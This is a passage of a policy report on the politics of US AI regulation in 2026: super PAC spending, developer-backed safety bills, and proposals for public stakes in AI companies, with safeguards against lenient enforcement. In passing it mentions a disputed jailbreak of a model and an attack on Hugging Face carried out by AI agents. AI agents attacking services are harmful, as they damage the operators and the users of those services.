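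### Election money on both sides

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both spent heavily through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that it did not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

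Public First put its spending at more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, NDTV Profit reported. Together, the two groups spent almost twelve times CAISI's yearly budget. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. A tracker that Stan cites counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate races.

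The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little in that seat. It may have gained more elsewhere if the race deterred legislators from writing similar laws. The campaign also cost the network a second $25 million donation, which Brockman cancelled after many OpenAI employees objected.

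AI super PACs then mostly avoided competitive races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In the largest such effort, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that President Trump had carried by 18 points.

Some donors gave far more in total than they gave to these networks. Miller and colleagues put the contributions of Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and those of the Brockmans at $50 million. Andreessen and Horowitz also invest in cryptocurrency and have other interests in Washington, so it is hard to say how much of their money was meant to influence AI policy.

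Companies also lobby officials directly. US law requires them to report regularly how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, but some of the most effective persuasion costs almost nothing. In May, for example, calls from technology leaders reportedly led President Trump to postpone a broader order on AI.

### The rules that developers ask for

Large developers now want some binding rules. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation, Reuters reported, two years after opposing California's SB 1047. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require frontier developers to report incidents within 72 hours, as New York's law does.

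Anthropic's draft would also let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model if it showed a court that the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. If this had been the only way to stop Fable 5 in June, the department would have had to persuade a judge that the disputed jailbreak could lead to harm on that scale.

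A court hearing would protect developers from an official with a grudge. It needn't take months, because American judges can issue temporary orders within days. But if the Commerce Department chose not to sue, perhaps to protect its own interest in the industry, no judge would see the evidence. The department would also need skilled testers to gather that evidence. The threshold would leave out many smaller incidents. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the department would have had to argue that the same agents might do something far worse.

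Even so, such a law could protect the public better than relying on companies to report incidents voluntarily. A careful developer also has an honest reason to want regulation. If it delays a model to fix a fault, it may lose customers to a careless rival, and a binding rule would make both companies fix their faults.

Critics suspect that developers want a weak national law to replace stronger state ones. Mills reported that Nick Penniman, whose group Issue One campaigns for political reform, described the industry's message about regulation as "Don't really do too much". The suspicion is reasonable if a federal bill overrides state laws, because Illinois's audits could then disappear without a national equivalent. Congress could prevent this by setting a national minimum and letting states set stricter rules.

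The objection that these rules would burden smaller rivals is weaker. According to capture theory, big companies can gain from costly rules, but reporting an incident costs little, and a law limited to the largest developers would exempt start-ups. The objection would be stronger against a duty to test or license every model before release.

### From elections to enforcement

A candidate's backers are a poor guide to what he will do in office. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, and that he later supported state AI rules the group's funders opposed. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters more than the industry's money. That fear should affect public votes on new laws more than enforcement, because voters can't punish a private decision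 to allow a model's release if they never hear about it.

Polls taken before a rule exists also can't show whether people will support it once they experience its drawbacks. Support might fall if regulators kept a popular model off the market for six months, or rise after a serious incident.

Spending records can mislead too. In June 2026 the government treated Anthropic, which backs the pro-regulation network, more harshly than OpenAI, whose president gave mainly to Republican campaigns. Political donations could explain the difference, but so could Anthropic's earlier disputes with officials. Researchers would need records of many more decisions to tell these explanations apart, including cases where officials found a fault in a model and still allowed its release.

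## Ways to separate public profit from safety enforcement

In 2026, OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump each suggested that the American public should own part of the leading AI companies. Any of these ideas would give the US government a larger financial interest in those companies. Several safeguards might let the public profit without making regulators lenient, and governments have tried some of them in other industries.

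### Proposals for a public stake

In April 2026, OpenAI published policy ideas that included a Public Wealth Fund in which every citizen would have a stake. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists the fund alongside audits of the most capable models, plans for containing dangerous systems and a way for companies to report incidents. The fund could invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to a passage quoted by Futurism. OpenAI left open who would supply the first money, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory".

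A more specific version emerged in July. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* relays a Financial Times report that chief executive Sam Altman had suggested a government-backed fund holding 5 per cent of each major American developer, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies would donate the shares. None of OpenAI's rivals had said whether it would take part, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Congress would probably have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide when to sell them and how to spend the proceeds.

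President Trump has been vaguer, telling reporters in June that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the American public (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). Altman had first raised the idea with him in 2025.

Senator Bernie Sanders's far larger proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would make companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI pay a one-time tax in new shares. The bill covers chips, data centres and robots as well as AI models. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company. A company with other businesses would first have to split off its AI business. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion,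 enough to pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

Anthropic's proposed fund would give the state no shares. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company, wholly owned by Anthropic, that would hold 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2 per cent each time Anthropic's value rose by 50 per cent above a baseline. The fund might donate to charities or directly pay groups such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The 5 per cent would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion at the valuations investors were discussing in October, according to The Standard (2026).

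Anthropic's fund avoids the conflict of interest because no government would lose money if a regulator delayed one of Anthropic's models. But unless Anthropic gives control to outsiders, the company would decide who benefits, and charities that rely on its money might hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic had not yet explained how it would govern the fund. According to Sanders's bill, Anthropic has also proposed a sovereign wealth fund for the AI industry, so it doesn't oppose public ownership in principle.

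### The dispute over government ownership

Critics expect a government that owns shares in AI companies to protect the value of those shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren worries that such a government would have a reason to rescue failing AI companies and to regulate safety less strictly in the meantime, according to Quartz. OpenAI's proposal became public while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who considered the offer a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

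The danger that a government will rescue a failing AI company doesn't depend much on whether it already owns shares in the company. The US government owned no part of the insurer AIG before rescuing it in 2008, and received its shares as part of the rescue. Sanders's bill forbids spending the fund's money on failing AI companies, but Congress could still give them money from elsewhere.

Sanders argues that ownership would make AI safer because the public could use its votes to block harmful decisions. A seven-member commission would cast those votes and choose directors for each company's board. Half the votes would be enough to block any proposal that needs a majority of shareholders. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, so most of the commission's influence over safety would come through its directors. The bill would let these directors put public safety ahead of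 profit without other shareholders being able to sue them for it. That answers the worry about leniency, since the owner's legal duties would go beyond making money.

The commission would also have to promote the companies' "financial solvency", giving it something close to a dual mandate. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year but doesn't require the fund to sell shares to raise the money, and frontier developers pay little or nothing in dividends. A commission under pressure to send out cheques would therefore have a reason to want higher profits, even if that meant releasing a model sooner.

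Another clause in Sanders's bill, which forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, could get in the way of safety. American Action Forum's *AI* warns that if the government sat on the boards of rival companies, it could direct the whole industry and weaken competition. The clause tries to prevent this, but it might also stop the commission from asking two developers to delay similar models until both had fixed the same fault. A common owner would otherwise be well placed to arrange such a delay, because it wouldn't care which of the two lost customers to the other.

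Others object to both Sanders's and Trump's ideas. Huddleston and DeHaven cite a legal scholar's argument that taking half of a company's shares would violate the constitutional ban on seizing private property without compensation. They also doubt that a donation can be voluntary when the government controls contracts and permits the company needs. They warn that a president could pressure a company to serve his political goals and claim he was protecting the public's investment. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) criticises OpenAI's paper for entangling business with government. These critics generally favour light regulation, so their alternative to public ownership wouldn't necessarily produce stricter enforcement.

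### Shares without votes, held by an independent fund

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts a small public stake if the government holds it passively. He would put the shares in a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and limit or suspend their voting rights. Any directors the fund appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial task. Sanders's plan is nearly the opposite, because it would give elected officials more control over the companies, while Kalash wants to stop politicians from controlling what AI models may say.

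Removing voting rights from the government's shares does not reduce its financial motive, because nonvoting shares can gain or lose just as much money. It also removes one way for the government to press a company to be safer. An independent manager for the shares helps more, because the officials who watch the share price would no longer decide on safety. But a president who could announce a large gain before an election would still care about the price.

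The US government's ownership of General Motors provides some evidence about safety enforcement when the government is a passive owner. The Treasury took about 61 per cent of the carmaker in 2009, promised to stay out of its daily management, and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later the company began recalling cars whose ignition switches could cut the engine and disable the airbags, a fault that the company's compensation scheme linked to 124 deaths. Federal safety officials had considered investigating in 2010, while the Treasury still owned shares, but decided against it.

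The same agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, when the government owned none of the company. Auditors later blamed poor training and weak analysis of crash data. The case shows that a lack of skill can easily look like favouritism towards a company the government owns, though it doesn't prove that passive ownership is harmless.

A fund's independence also depends on its managers. Under Sanders's bill, the president would choose commissioners from lists supplied by House and Senate leaders, and at most four of the seven could belong to one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The law protects members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the same words, but President Trump dismissed one in 2025.

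### A broad fund instead of AI shares

A government could sell its AI shares and invest the money across the whole economy. If a regulator then delayed a model, the fund would lose a little on the developer but might avoid losses at the hospitals and banks the model could have harmed. The government's interest would be closer to the encompassing interest that Olson described. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only abroad, so its holdings give the government no reason to protect Norwegian companies.

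OpenAI and Sanders have both invoked Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaska puts part of its oil royalties into the fund, which invests in many industries around the world. If a safety order closed an oil field for a month, the dividend would hardly change. Sanders's fund would hold AI shares, so its payments would fall if their price fell. In that respect, OpenAI's original idea of a diversified fund is closer to Alaska's than Sanders's is.

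A yearly payment can also give its recipients a reason to resist safety rules. Alaska's governor Bill Walker halved the state's yearly dividend in 2016 to help close a budget gap, and the resulting anger hurt him politically. If Americans came to expect $1,000 a year from AI shares, they might oppose a costly safety order even if the treasury kept none of the money.

The main practical difficulty is converting donated shares into a broad fund. While the government waits to sell, it wants the price to stay high, so the months before a sale might be the worst time for it to judge a model's safety. It could reduce this problem by having an outside manager sell a fixed number of shares each month, whatever the price. With a broad fund, the government would still have some financial interest in AI, because a few technology companies make up a large part of the American stock market.

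### A regulator outside the department that owns the shares

Moving either CAISI or the Intel shares out of the Commerce Department would separate testing from that investment. Sanders's bill would keep the AI shares away from CAISI by putting them in the Treasury, but the Treasury secretary leads the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which is supposed to warn of dangers to the financial system. If AI shares were dangerously overpriced, he would have to say so while his department held trillions of dollars' worth of them.

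Separating profit from enforcement means no single official has to weigh the share price against a safety order. The separation fails if the regulator still depends on the companies for knowledge, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, or if the president can dismiss its leaders. The regulator would also need enough money to hire engineers who understand the models without the developers' help.

### A levy, and what drug fees show

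A levy could give the regulator that money without a yearly vote in Congress. Some proposed AI charges, such as a share of pre-tax profits or a tax on tokens (the pieces of text that models process), are meant to share AI's gains with the public. They would pay for oversight or incident response only if Congress reserved the proceeds for it. The levy could be small, since a 0.5% charge on one developer's annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's current budget.

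The EU already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. Each pays at most 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A levy on AI profits would have the same weakness, since a developer can sell a dangerous model for years before it earns a profit. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the first fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had set the method for calculating them through the wrong procedure, but gave the Commission time to correct the mistake.

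A levy based on revenue could make the regulator depend on the industry's growth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids much of this dependence by setting its fees to cover most of its budget. If an AI levy worked the same way and one company's sales fell, the others would pay slightly more and the regulator's income would stay the same.

Drug regulation is the best-studied example of a regulator paid by the companies it judges. Since 1992, most companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply to sell a new drug. The FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug. In return, the FDA agreed to decide most applications by a deadline, and its reviews became much faster.

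Researchers disagree about whether the fees made approved drugs less safe. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began with those approved in the eight years after. It found that 3.1 per cent of the earlier drugs and 3.5 per cent of the later ones had been withdrawn for safety reasons. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

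Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported more worrying results in 2008: approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later. After FDA staff challenged the data, the researchers corrected some errors, but they found the same pattern in a further study in 2012.

Faster approval also helped patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that it had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had taken at most about 56,000. The comparison may be less favourable for AI, because delaying a slightly better chatbot will cause few deaths, though delaying a medical system might cause some.

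The harm in Carpenter's studies seems to come more from the deadlines than from the fees. But the fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including the deadlines, with the industry before each renewal. Early versions of the law also barred the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. An AI levy could avoid these problems if it had no expiry date, set no deadline for approving models, and paid for incident response as well as testing before release.

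### Review by courts and other governments

Outside review lets someone with no stake correct a lenient decision, as other European regulators did with Ireland's draft fines. It works best when the first regulator must write a decision that others can examine, because if officials discuss a fault in private and then ignore it, there is nothing to review.

American courts are more willing to stop an agency from exceeding its powers than to make it use them. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue polluters directly and sue the Environmental Protection Agency if it fails to do something the law requires. An AI law could similarly require CAISI to publish each serious fault it finds and let affected people sue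 if it doesn't.

Other governments could also test a model before allowing it into their markets. A US stake might make them more careful. Quartz notes that allies might ask whether a company so close to the US government is independent, as the United States asked about the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. But foreign regulators may want to protect their own AI companies from American competition, or fear American retaliation if they block a model. Altman has proposed an international forum, led by the United States, to set AI standards. It would be a weak check unless other members could overrule the United States.

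### Liability that ownership cannot waive

Victims can sometimes sue a company even if the regulator did nothing. Kalash wants any public stake in a company to come with a rule that the company gets no exemption from liability or competition law. He points to the EU's new product liability rules, which treat software, including AI systems, as a product. Under them, a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless.

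Lawsuits can still fail. Plaintiffs may struggle to prove which system caused the harm, and a developer can go bankrupt before it pays. The government may also take the company's side, as the state attorneys general did when they asked a judge to lower Philip Morris's bond. Even if a law forbids waivers, a later Congress could grant one. Requiring developers to carry insurance would help victims of smaller incidents, but no insurer could cover the largest.

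### A 5 per cent stake and a 50 per cent stake

Suppose a regulator orders a six-month delay that lowers a developer's value by 10 per cent. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and one with a 50 per cent stake would lose $42.6 billion. If the order affected every company in Sanders's fund equally, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. Voters would notice the smaller payment, though they might accept it if they understood the danger.

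| Safeguard | With a 5% stake | With a 50% stake | Effect on leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes | Gives up little influence | Gives up control of the company | Leaves the financial motive unchanged |
| Independent fund | Keeps regulators away from a modest holding | President and voters still care about a huge one | Weakens the motive for some officials |
| Broad fund | Could replace the shares over several years | Could take decades | Removes most of the motive that comes from the shares |
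| Separate regulator | Useful if it has skilled staff | Needs strong protection from the president | Shields officials from the motive |
| Levy without yearly votes | Easily pays for testing | Easily pays for testing | Protects the regulator's budget |
| Courts or other governments | Can expose or overturn a decision | Same, but the owner has more reason to resist | Makes leniency visible and sometimes corrects it |
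| Liability | Public bears 5% of the company's losses | Public bears half | Makes the company pay even if the regulator is lenient |

The government already has a financial interest in a company's profits because it taxes them. In the earlier illustration, the 21 per cent profit tax took about five times as much as a 5 per cent stake, so selling the shares would leave most of the government's financial interest in place. The stronger argument against a small stake is a president's political interest in the share price.

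A 50 per cent stake brings in nearly twice as much as the tax, so selling it would make a large difference. But the fund couldn't sell $7 trillion of shares quickly without driving down their price, and Sanders wants it to keep the votes that come with them. So his plan would have to rely on the commission to put safety first, and on courts and other governments to notice when it didn't. The bill requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter, but outsiders would also need to see the safety tests to judge whether it had voted well.
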